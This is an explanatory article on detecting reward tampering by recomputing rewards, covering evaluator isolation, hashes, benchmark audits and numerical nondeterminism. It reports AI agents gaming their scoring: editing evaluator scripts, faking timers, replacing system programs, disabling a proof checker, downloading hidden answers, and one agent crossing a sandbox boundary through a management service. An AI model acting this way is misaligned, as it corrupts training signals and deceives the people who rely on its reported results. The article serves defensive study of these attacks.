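The fooled sensor and the false rule in both programs are cases of shared corruption, which part (ii) of the theorem in *STAR-GRPO* covers. If an attack adds the same amount to every score that the defender can compare, the differences between the scores don't change. Tian and colleagues prove that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of any test based on those differences then add up to at least 1, so the test is no better than flagging rewards at random.

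### Why skill, size and thresholds don't matter

Recomputation can distinguish the clean and attacked worlds whose logs are identical, because the defender has a different reward function in each. If the designers chose the patrol rule $R'$, the defender applies $R'$ and finds no residuals. If they chose the delivery rule $R$ and an adversary replaced it with $R'$, the defender applies $R$ and flags every move for which the two rules give different rewards.

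The proof also doesn't depend on how the logged reward became wrong. It covers disk errors and both crude and sophisticated attacks, including attacks the defender has never seen before.

In their work on virtual machines, Haeberlen and colleagues downloaded 26 Counterstrike cheats from internet forums. All 26 had to run inside the virtual machine, where they would make the replay diverge from the log, so the researchers concluded that an audit would detect every one without prior knowledge of how it worked. Four would be detectable in any form. One of these is unlimited ammunition, since no correct copy of the game lets a player with $k$ rounds fire more than $k$ shots. The other 22 were detectable only as their makers had built them. A cheat that aims the player's gun, for instance, could be rebuilt to run outside the virtual machine and send false input through the USB port.

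If the premises hold, even a skilled adversary can't hide reward tampering from a check that subtracts the recomputed reward from the reported one. But the adversary may be able to make a premise false by making a sensor give a false reading or by changing the defender's code.

The size of the change doesn't matter, because recomputation flags any nonzero residual, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. It can detect one small change to one reward in a log of millions, whereas statistical tests generally need a large change or many altered rewards to distinguish tampering from ordinary variation.

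The check also has no threshold to learn. Tian and colleagues show that some methods based on subtraction need one because the observed and canonical rewards for the same answer can differ even without an attack, which makes zero a poor threshold. They measure the usual difference on trusted answers and choose a threshold so that their method reduces the influence of a clean answer with probability at most $\alpha$. This guarantee requires new clean answers to resemble the trusted ones. They also warn that a difference doesn't by itself prove an attack.

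Any cut-off above zero is a compromise between false alarms and missed tampering. *PeerReview* makes a similar comparison with intrusion detection systems, many of which use rules of thumb and must balance the two kinds of error. Replaying a trusted copy of the software avoids this compromise because it produces the exact correct output.

### Step checks and episode totals

A defender who compares only the total reward for each run, to save work, is no longer guaranteed to detect all tampering. The honest and reordered logs both total 6 because the residuals of +11 and −11 cancel. If the five premises hold, a check on totals still raises no false alarms, since an honest run's residuals are all zero and so add up to zero. But it misses any tampering whose residuals add up to zero. In a five-step run, an adversary can change four rewards freely and then set the fifth to keep the total the same.

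Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Many learners multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 3.12 for the honest log and 5.80 for the reordered one, which would reveal this change. But an adversary who knows $\gamma$ can add 0.9 to the first reward and subtract 1 from the second, which leaves the discounted total the same because $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$.

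Comparing total rewards is enough if the total is the only number that training or the scoreboard uses. For example, when a language model gets a single reward for a complete answer, the defender checks that reward. If the learner uses rewards for individual steps, the defender has to compare the reward for each step.

### Is the result true by definition?

The proof is short. A reward has been tampered with if its logged value differs from $R(x_t)$, and the check flags it if that value differs from $R(\hat{x}_t)$. If the record is accurate, $\hat{x}_t = x_t$, so the check flags exactly the rewards that were tampered with.

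This is partly true, because the check can find only what the definition of tampering covers, and no proof will enable it to detect that the robot left its parcel behind. *PeerReview* has the same limitation and describes it as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Its example is a shared storage network in which users declare how much space they will contribute. Replay can't expose freeloaders if the rules allow a contribution of zero, because they are following the rules, but it can expose anyone who refuses to provide a required minimum.

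But the defender has only a record of the event, and an adversary may have reasons to falsify it. The proof lists what must be true for the defender to rely on that record. The defender can therefore answer five narrower questions about the record, the code, the comparison and the coverage, instead of the open-ended question of what an adversary might do to the log. Most of the difficulty is in making the premises true, which is why *PeerReview* devotes much of its design to signed logs and witnesses and relatively little to the replay itself.

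If the check flags a reward that nobody altered, or misses one that the defender altered as a test, the theorem implies that at least one premise must be false. Experiments in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) show how this can happen. They had language model agents train machine learning models and let the agents edit the script that scored the results. A second script calculated a reference score. In control runs, the agents made no edits, yet the reported and reference scores differed in 7 of 120 runs with the model TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen.

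A defender who treated every mismatch as tampering would have raised false alarms in about 6% and 3% of these runs, so the premises can't all have held. Atinafu and Cohen suggest that such mismatches can come from benchmark noise or subtle differences between copies of a dataset. They label a mismatch inconclusive unless they also find other evidence, such as a change to the evaluator's code, which is sensible for anyone who doubts the premises.

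### Why not just replace the logged reward?

If the premises hold, the recomputed reward is correct, and a defender who can compute it in time should train the agent on it. Tampering with the logged reward would then not affect what the agent learns, so also comparing the two rewards may seem pointless.

*The Fault Detection Problem* distinguishes two ways of handling faults in computer systems. Masking hides the symptoms of a fault from users, while detection identifies the faulty component so that someone can isolate and repair it. The paper describes the two approaches as largely complementary. Replacing a false reward is a form of masking, because the learner receives the correct number but whatever corrupted the old one may still be active.

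Detecting tampering provides evidence of the breach. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel warn that if a system hides the effects of faulty machines, they can accumulate until there are too many for it to cope with. They also argue that the risk of exposure deters some people from cheating. Replacing the reported score with the trusted one can destroy this evidence. In the settings where Atinafu and Cohen protected the evaluator, their software always set the reported score to the trusted one, so the two could never differ. A defender can avoid this by storing the original score and its difference from the trusted one before replacing it.

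The residuals also help to locate the breach. One false reward in a month of correct ones suggests that someone edited a log entry. If every ordinary step since Tuesday afternoon has a residual of +11, a change to the evaluator on Tuesday is a more likely cause. Neither pattern is proof, and the residuals don't identify the culprit. *PeerReview* can trace a fault to a particular computer, but only because every computer signs its messages. Anyone with the record, the code and the log can repeat the calculation.

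A flag is a reason to distrust other data. Someone who could change the rewards may also have been able to change the saved observations or the agent itself. Even if only the rewards were false, the agent may have learned from them before anyone noticed. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026), a study of AI agents that test computer systems for security flaws, describes agents that had already trained on a corrupted reward. It concludes that "behavior contamination has no offline fix", and the researchers had to rerun the entire comparison of learning methods.

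The delivery robot could have the same problem. After a week of training on the patrol rule, its log might consist mostly of trips in and out of square 3. The defender could recompute every reward in that log correctly and still have hardly any deliveries for the robot to learn from. Without a flag, nobody would know that the robot needed fresh data.

Detection can also happen after the learner reads the reward, whereas replacement has to happen before. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* counts this as an advantage, because a system can postpone its checks until it is less busy. Until the checks run, however, the agent may keep learning from false rewards. The paper also acknowledges that detection isn't enough when a fault does serious and irreversible damage. If the defender can recompute every reward before training, the best policy is to do so, use the recomputed values, and keep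 the residuals.

### Changes that do no harm

Some changes that the check flags don't affect the best policy. If someone doubled all of the robot's rewards, the check would flag every step, but the robot should still go straight to the dock. Other changes are too small to achieve what an attacker wants, as in the environments that *When Can You Poison Rewards?* classifies as not attackable.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious family of harmless changes. They were studying reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

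$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, each potential that one step adds is subtracted by the next, which leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If the potential is zero where the run ends, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_1)$. This sum depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

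For the delivery robot, let $\gamma = 1$. Set the potential to 11 on squares 3, 4 and 5, and to 0 on squares 1 and 2 and at the dock. Moving from square 2 to square 3 now earns an extra 11, and moving from square 5 to the dock earns 11 less. The log for a straight run is therefore −1, +10, −1, −1, −1, the same as the reordered log. The check flags steps 2 and 5 as before, but this time the change is harmless.

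Suppose the robot is on square 3. Under the original rule, it can earn a total of 8 by going forward to the dock, or 6 by stepping back before going to the dock. With the extra rewards, the totals are −3 and −5. Both have fallen by 11, the potential of square 3, so going forward is still better by 2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most an agent can expect to earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so every action in the same state loses the same amount.

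The patrol rule $R'$ produces the same log on a straight run, yet it ruins the robot. The difference appears only when the robot turns back:

| Move | Original rule | Shaped rule | Patrol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| square 2 to square 3 | −1 | +10 | +10 |
| square 3 back to square 2 | −1 | −12 | −1 |
| Total for the round trip | −2 | −2 | +9 |

The shaped rule takes back the bonus when the robot leaves square 3 in the wrong direction, but the patrol rule doesn't, so under the patrol rule the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't have the potential form. On a straight run, the residuals are 0, +11, 0, 0, −11 under both rules, so a defender who has only that run's log can't tell whether the tampering was harmless.

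Small details can make a harmless change harmful. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the original theorem applies to runs that continue forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that, for runs of limited length, the potential must be zero in every state where a run can end.

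Suppose the designers stop every run after five steps, wherever the robot is. Under the original rule, a robot that reaches the dock earns 6, and one that wanders between squares 3 and 4 until time runs out earns −5. Under the shaped rule, the wandering robot keeps its bonus of 11, which raises its total to 6, the same as a robot that delivers.

Even if the best policy stays the same, learning it may take longer. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates of the $Q$ values. Learning takes longer when those estimates are poor, because the learner has to correct them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the choice of potential affects the speed of learning. An adversary could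 therefore use shaping to waste limited training time without changing the best policy.

The objection is correct that a residual doesn't measure harm. To judge the harm, the defender has to work out how the false rule treats moves that may not appear in the log, and how long the agent will train on that rule. But dismissing a flag because the change looks harmless would be unwise, since whoever made the change was able to alter the rewards and may do so again.

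## Keeping the reward code out of the agent's reach

The proof assumes that the defender's reward code is the authorized version and runs intact. This assumption is hardest to satisfy when the agent is a language model that writes and runs software, because the program that scores its work is often a file on the same computer.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured how exposed such programs are. They told three leading language models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them. Working from a command line and unable to read the scoring code, the agents still found a way to cheat on 323 tasks (16%). An overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, later put the share at 22% of 1,860 tasks. The two audits differ sharply on Terminal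 Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, where the earlier audit found 13 of 89 tasks open to cheating and the later one found 47. Both count 3,632 successful hacks, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers sorted hacks into tasks, not from new attacks.

Many of these hacks don't change the scoring code. In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual display, and the evaluator runs a system program to check which screen resolutions are available. An agent passed by replacing that program with one that printed the expected answer. Protecting the reward code therefore also requires protecting everything it relies on.

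### Copies, hashes and separate machines

The simplest protection is to keep a clean copy of the reward code outside the agent's workspace, the set of files the agent can edit. The defender scores with the clean copy, so the agent's edits to the version in its workspace don't affect the result.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it shows whether the file has changed. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The defender stores the authorized file's fingerprint somewhere safe and compares it with that of the file about to run. Checking only at the start of a run would miss later changes. In the hundreds of cheating runs that Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied in *BenchShield*, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. Checking only at the end can also fail, since an agent could restore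 the original file after using the altered one.

A matching hash of the evaluator's code also doesn't rule out tampering with the files and software that the code depends on. Suppose the delivery robot's evaluator reads the position of the dock from a settings file. An adversary who changes that setting to square 3 gets the patrol rule, and the hash still matches. Changes to the libraries that the code calls or the interpreter that runs it can also alter the reward without changing the hash. The defender has to fix the versions of the settings, libraries and interpreter and store them with the code, for example in a container image (a packaged snapshot of the software that a program needs).

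Even with the right files, the evaluator can produce the wrong result if the agent's code runs in the same process, because code in one process shares memory. KernelBench, for instance, scores code for graphics processors partly by its speed. Zhong and colleagues describe submissions that appear infinitely fast because they tamper with the clock function the evaluator calls. Moving the timer into a separate process that the submission can't modify would prevent this. Two processes on one machine may still share a disk, so a separate container or machine gives stronger protection.

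### Four levels of protection in one experiment

Atinafu and Cohen compared several of these defences in the benchmark with the unexplained mismatches mentioned earlier. Each run began with a fresh workspace containing the data, a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the score calculation. The agent proposed edits, and the benchmark software applied them, trained a model and scored it. The three tasks were predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small photographs, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents used the language models TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, with 7 billion, which are both far smaller than the models people now use as coding agents.

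An agent could cheat by editing the code that computes or reports the score. It could also let its model see the test data during training, which Atinafu and Cohen call leakage. They ran scripted attacks of both kinds under four sets of rules, which they call trust regimes, with 120 runs per regime for each language model:

| Regime | Code that determines the score | Test data during training | Tampering succeeds | Leakage succeeds |
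|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully mutable | Workspace copy, which the agent can edit | Readable | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | Clean copy outside the workspace | Readable | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | Workspace copy, which the agent can edit | Blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Fully locked | Clean copy outside the workspace | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same with both language models. Each defence stopped the attack it was designed to stop but not the other, so at least one attack succeeded in every run except under full locking. The 95% confidence interval for the overall attack success rate under full locking is 0 to 3%, but it accounts only for chance variation in these scripted attacks, and a more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

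Locking the evaluator can't stop leakage, because a model that has memorized the test answers really does score well. Recomputing its score would give the same result.

Atinafu and Cohen also tested two agents given only an ordinary instruction to improve the score. Neither read the test data during training, but half of the runs included edits to the evaluator. Half of the runs with an editable evaluator ended with a compromised score, compared with none of the runs with a locked one.

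That figure of one half may not describe either agent. Each agent supplied half of the runs, and the rate was 0.5 with both language models, as it would be if one agent always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The paper's text doesn't give separate figures for the two agents, so it's unclear whether this happened. If it did, the experiment found one agent design that tampers every time, rather than two that each tamper half the time. The definition of an attempt also includes any proposed edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose. But the edits weren't all harmless, because the reported scores in the unlocked regimes often exceeded the reference scores by a wide margin.

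### Mismatches in honest runs

All 11 mismatches in the control runs, where the agent edited nothing, occurred in the fully mutable regime (7 with TinyLlama and 4 with Qwen). A defender who treated every mismatch as tampering would falsely flag about 4.6% of the 240 control runs in that regime.

Atinafu and Cohen suggest benchmark noise as one cause, but their own results make it harder to accept as a general explanation. The workspace evaluator also reports its own score in the regime that blocks test data during training, yet none of that regime's 240 control runs produced a mismatch. If the true rate were 4.6% in both regimes and the runs were independent, the probability of seeing no mismatches would be about 1 in 80,000. Some difference between the two regimes therefore seems to matter, though the paper doesn't identify it.

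Atinafu and Cohen's detectors flag a run as compromised if the evaluator's hash has changed or their file log records the training code reading forbidden files. None of the 960 control runs in the four regimes set off a false alarm, which was partly to be expected because an agent that edits nothing can't change the evaluator's hash. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that an agent might manipulate the score without changing the hash, and that their file log can miss reads by other programs that the training script starts. They leave checks on dependencies and configuration to future work.

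The experiment also doesn't measure how well recomputation detects tampering. In the regimes with a locked evaluator, the software overwrites the reported score with the reference score, which leaves nothing to detect. In the other regimes the two scores can differ, but Atinafu and Cohen promise a clean external reference only for the locked regimes. An agent can edit the workspace copy of the reference code too. A fair test would keep the agent's reported score and compute a second score outside the workspace. Their software already does both, but in different regimes.

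In control runs, where the agent left the evaluator alone, full locking increased the median running time by about 2%. With the two ordinary agents, locking the evaluator increased it by 25–31%, while blocking test data alone added a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that those agents triggered. The computation needed to recalculate a reward also depends on the reward. Scoring an image classifier requires running it on a whole test set, whereas the delivery robot's reward takes one comparison.

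### What a separate environment prevents

Zeng and colleagues moved the evaluator to a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent can't modify. Only files listed in an output specification pass from the agent's environment to the evaluator's. Their software makes the first version of this list by running a known correct solution and recording which files it changes.

They then had three strong models attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks before and after the move. Some attackers had no help, some received descriptions of published exploits, and some could read the evaluator's code. An attack counted if it earned the target reward and GPT-5.6 Sol judged it to be a hack, so Sol also judged its own attacks. These are the success rates per attempt, before and after separation:

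| Attacker | No help | Given published exploits | Can read the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% | 95.4% → 18.3% | 99.3% → 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% | 88.2% → 3.9% | 82.4% → 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% | 23.2% → 3.3% | 83.3% → 78.4% |

Separation defeated most of the published exploits. It made little difference to attackers who could read the evaluator, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded slightly more often afterwards. An agent that can read the reward code but not change it can still search for submissions that the code scores wrongly. The proof doesn't require the code to be secret, because the defender's copy would give such a submission the same wrong score, and there would be no tampering to detect. But secrecy evidently makes these submissions harder to find.

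To close the remaining gaps, Zeng and colleagues had one agent attack the evaluator repeatedly while another repaired it after each success. This reduced Opus 5's attack success rate with access to the code from 96.1% to 63.1%. Repairs can also break an evaluator. Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts was 93.1% with the original evaluators and 91.2% after the full process, which tests every repair against known good solutions. A single round of repairs without such tests reduced it to 83.0%. Each accepted repair also changes the authorized reward code, so recomputing old rewards with the repaired code will produce mismatches in honest runs. The defender therefore needs to log which version of the code produced each reward.

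Isolation was also only one of several steps in *RECEIPT* (2026), which describes an agent that looks for cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser. Precision, the share of confirmed findings that were genuine, was 45% when the agent judged its own success. Replacing that judgment with a test in a real browser, which should have been stricter, lowered precision to 9% because the agent often altered the server's files or database to trigger the test. Isolating the environment raised precision to 19%. Restricting what the agent could submit raised it to 44%, and it reached 100% only when an attack also had to cross from the attacker's side to the victim's.

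### Seven requirements and the parts that need trust

Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield to check the whole route from an agent's actions to its score. They sorted known failures into seven kinds, each of which breaks a different requirement:

| Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent never sees protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the evaluator |
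| Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the evaluator |
| Reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the trusted evaluator's output |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or garbled result never counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs don't leak protected material or affect later runs |
| Semantic adequacy | A passing result means what the benchmark intends |

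Recomputing the reward with a clean copy of the reward code would expose a breach of reward provenance whenever the false score differed from the true one. It wouldn't expose a pass caused by a crash if the authorized code itself counts crashes as passes, because the clean copy would do the same.

For the first six requirements, Zheng and colleagues wrote a formal model of a benchmark run. They used a model checker, a program that explores the states the model can reach, to confirm that safe configurations never break the rules. This verifies the formal model, not the actual sandbox. Semantic adequacy depends on meaning, so BenchShield uses language models to judge it, each seeing only the evidence for its own question. Their answers can flag a run but can't alter the recorded events.

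These protections depend on a trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the conclusions to hold. For BenchShield, these are the host machine, its operating system and container software, and BenchShield's own components for validating the setup, enforcing the rules, recording evidence, isolating the evaluator and issuing verdicts. The base excludes the agent, its workspace and any code supplied with the task except the evaluator, which BenchShield trusts only when it runs inside its boundary on validated inputs.

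A host can be less secure than a task's designers assume. In one run, an agent without administrator rights found that the sandbox's management service would accept its requests, and used it to put an answer in a protected output folder. The evaluator rejected the answer and the score was 0, but the agent had crossed a boundary that the designers were relying on. The service was part of the sandbox and appeared in none of the task's files, so the designers could not have discovered it by inspecting those files.

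Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much cheating each kind of isolation would have prevented, using 178 task packages in which agents had cheated. For each of the first four dimensions, running the evaluator in a separate environment would have closed the routes in 82–95% of the exposed packages. Making the task's files read-only would have closed about a third of the authority routes, and blocking network access would have closed only 2% of routes. None of these measures would have helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy.

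Those percentages don't measure the same thing as the worse-looking rates for Claude Opus 5, which still succeeded in 30.1% of its unaided attempts after separation. Zheng and colleagues checked whether the route an agent had taken would still exist, whereas Zeng and colleagues let agents look for another route.

### Exposed tasks and cheating agents

An agent may not cheat even when a task allows it. To study the difference between having a way to cheat and using it, Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and three annotators independently reviewed each. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%.

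The 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers kept only runs with complete records and deliberately included attempts that someone had asked the agent to make. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, also supplied 383 of the 456 runs. Zheng and colleagues cite the 69% as confirming the scale of the problem, but runs selected this way can't support that claim.

They tested BenchShield on 144 cases built from 60 of these tasks. The honest cases ran a reference solution or used an agent that had guidance on how to solve the task properly, and the exploit cases replayed recorded attacks. BenchShield had to recognize safe runs, honest runs on exposed tasks, and exploits:

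| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no exposed route | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an exposed route | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict in 126 of the 144 cases and was right in 121, which is 96% of its verdicts (the reported accuracy) and 84% of all cases. It caught 50 of the 60 exploits, a detection rate of 83%, and wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 honest runs, a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. All three false alarms were in exposed tasks, where mistakes are easiest to make. A full check cost $5–$10 per case, mostly for the language models. The part that checks only the recorded events needed no model and took less than two minutes.

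When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the transcript of the agent's work and the final result, it classified 36% of runs correctly. The gap between 96% and 36% isn't a reliable measure of what the extra evidence adds, because the two figures come from different sets of runs and the transcript reader had to choose between two labels with no option to abstain. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so reversing all its answers would have made it right about 64% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts carry too little signal, but that should produce accuracy near 50%. Something in the transcripts or the instructions seems to have misled the model.

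### Full marks from an isolated evaluator

Isolation still leaves gaps. In two cases from Terminal-Bench 3, the agent earned the full reward of 1.00 from an evaluator that ran in the agent's own environment.

One task asked for a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check the finished proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof together with a setting that switched off the kernel's check. The evaluator applied the submission to its own copy of the project, rebuilt everything from scratch and accepted the proof. The file that the agent was supposed to submit had changed how the evaluator worked, even though nobody had edited the evaluator itself.

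Whether this counts as tampering depends on what the reward function includes. If the kernel's check is part of the authorized rule, the true reward is 0, and the assumption that the code was intact is false because it ran without that check. If the rule is whatever the evaluator does with a submission, the reward is correct and the designers wrote a bad rule. In either case, a defender who runs a clean copy of the evaluator on the same submission gets 1.00 again, so the residual is zero.

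The other task asked the agent to work out which billing records belonged to the same telecom customer. The agent found a public copy of the task online, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests. Another agent earned the same reward by analysing the records as intended, and no test of the final file could distinguish the two submissions. The evaluator worked correctly, but the first agent had used a forbidden method to get the correct result.

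Inputs can still influence isolated code, and the danger is greatest when an input is itself a program. In another case, the task was to write a program that plans movements for a simulated two-legged robot. When the evaluator ran it, the submitted program rewrote the file describing the robot's body so that the robot weighed almost nothing, and nearly any movement would then satisfy the physics checks. The agent never touched that file during its own run, and restoring a clean copy before running the submission would not help because the program would rewrite it again. Some data formats carry a similar risk because opening a file can run code hidden inside it. Zheng and colleagues found several evaluators that opened submissions this way.

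A narrow output specification removes some of these openings. For one programming task, Zeng and colleagues at first transferred the agent's whole project folder to the isolated evaluator, including test files that could replace the genuine tests. Their repair process restricted the transfer to the one source file that the agent had to fix and took the tests from the evaluator's side. This restriction wouldn't have been enough for the Lean task, where the harmful setting was inside the file that had to be transferred.

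Running the submission in one environment and scoring its output in another also helps. The movement planner could produce its list of joint positions in its own sandbox, and the evaluator could then test those positions against a clean description of the robot. The submission could still output bad positions, but it couldn't change the robot's weight in the description used for scoring.

Recomputing the delivery robot's reward is easier to protect for the same reason. If the reward code accepts only the three plain values recorded for each step (two squares and a motor command), nothing in the record can switch off a check or rewrite a file. A false value in the record could still produce a false reward.

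## Which rewards can be computed again

Even with intact reward code, the defender needs every input the original calculation used, a comparison that treats equal rewards as equal, and enough time to check every step. This is easy for the delivery robot because its reward depends on one recorded square and is always −1 or +10. Many rewards used to train language models are harder to recompute, and some can't be recomputed because they come from events that happen only once.

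### From game scores to one-time outcomes

The table lists common kinds of reward, starting with the easiest to recompute:

| Reward | Why a second calculation may differ | What the defender should store |
|---|---|---|
| Game score or simulator formula | Random events, or a new version of the game | States, actions, random seed and software version |
| Unit tests or answer check | Time limits, or different supporting software | The exact submission, the tests or reference answer, and a container image |
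| Reward that depends on history | Missing earlier events | The full history, or a trusted snapshot of any running values |
| Sampled judgment by a language model | Random sampling and rounding | The prompt, model version, settings, seed and full reply |
| Human rating | People change their minds | The original rating, signed by the rater |
| Outcome observed once | The event won't happen again | An independent record of the outcome |

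A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A game that stores its seed can therefore repeat its dice rolls.

The table ranks rewards by how well they repeat, which has little to do with whether they are right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. A rule-based checker that makes this mistake once will make it on every rerun, so the residual is zero. The paper models such mistakes as random noise, meaning differences between the checker's verdict and the correct one, but a defender who recomputes rewards cares about differences between two runs of the same checker.

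### Inputs from outside the step

A record can contain the whole of an answer and still lack something that the reward depends on. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to solve maths and coding problems within a requested length. Its reward was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\lvert l_{\text{target}} - l_y \rvert,$$

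where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $l_y$ is the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes), and $\alpha$ was 0.0003. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens earns 0.7 if the target was 4,000 tokens and 0.1 if it was 2,000. A defender who stored only the answer couldn't tell which reward was right. Storing the prompt solves the problem, because the prompt states the target.

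Other rewards depend on earlier steps. If the delivery robot got a bonus of 1 for its first visit to each square, the move from square 2 to square 3 would earn 0 on its first visit to square 3 and −1 after that. To recompute the reward, the defender would need to know which squares the robot had already visited.

Some training programs use running normalization, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of all rewards so far to keep the scale steady, so each normalized reward depends on earlier ones. A defender could copy the standard deviation from the training log, but an earlier false reward would then affect both the logged and the recomputed reward, which is shared corruption. Rebuilding the standard deviation from trusted records avoids this, but one false reward will then cause residuals at many later steps, even if nobody touched those rewards.

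Normalizing within a group has the same effect on a smaller scale. Jaghouar and colleagues used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the training program compares their rewards. In the standard method, each answer's advantage, the number that tells training how strongly to encourage it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

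After normalization, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If an adversary changes the third reward to 1, the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. All four have changed, and the advantages of the two correct answers have fallen. The defender should therefore store and compare the rewards before normalization, where only the third answer has a residual, and then check the normalization separately.

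### Numerical differences between machines

Rewards computed by a neural network may differ slightly from run to run, even with identical inputs. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to floating-point addition, in which the order of the numbers affects the rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the split often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A model can therefore give slightly different results depending on how busy the server is.

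Number formats also affect reproducibility. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of a model's top token varied with batch size, the number of requests processed together. The average standard deviation was 0.002–0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 0.0003–0.0008 in FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision.

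Differences this small can still change a reward. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Even with random sampling switched off, the outputs of reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens.

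Exact comparison is still possible on fixed hardware. Engineers have written GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *DiFR*, a verifier using these programs and the same model, software and type of device can rerun the model once and require identical results. The programs slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, and results may still differ between GPU architectures.

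If the original run and the recomputation may use different hardware, the defender needs to allow for small numerical differences. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares each run with an ideal calculation at full precision. If rounding is the only cause of error, the distance between the two should follow a stable distribution. A substituted model should produce larger distances. Both calculations must use the same text, because one different token can change the tokens that follow. The defender can ensure this by feeding the recorded reply back into the judge and comparing the probabilities at each token.

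*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) sets each tolerance between the noise of a correct program and the error of a wrong one, with a wide margin on both sides where possible. This is a sensible way to find programming mistakes, but an adversary can choose a change smaller than the tolerance.

A tolerance check can also miss NaN ("not a number"), the value that a computer returns for calculations such as 0/0. A rule that flags residuals larger than 0.01 won't flag a logged reward of NaN, because the residual is also NaN and standard arithmetic treats "NaN is larger than 0.01" as false. The defender should test for NaN separately. Programs often mishandle NaN and infinite values. In the same paper, 34.2% of the accepted GPU programs to which the test applied failed to pass them on correctly.

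### Judgments by models and people

A language model that judges answers often samples its reply at random. Suppose a judge passes a borderline answer 90% of the time. Two untampered calls then give different verdicts with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$. If the judge fails the answer and an adversary changes the logged verdict to a pass, a second call will differ from the log only 10% of the time. On this answer, rerunning the judge flags untampered verdicts more often than verdicts changed from fail to pass.

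Storing the judge's reply works better. The first reply then counts as part of what happened, like the result of a coin toss, and the reward code only has to turn it into a number, which it can do exactly. The defender has to collect the reply directly from the judge, before an adversary can edit it.

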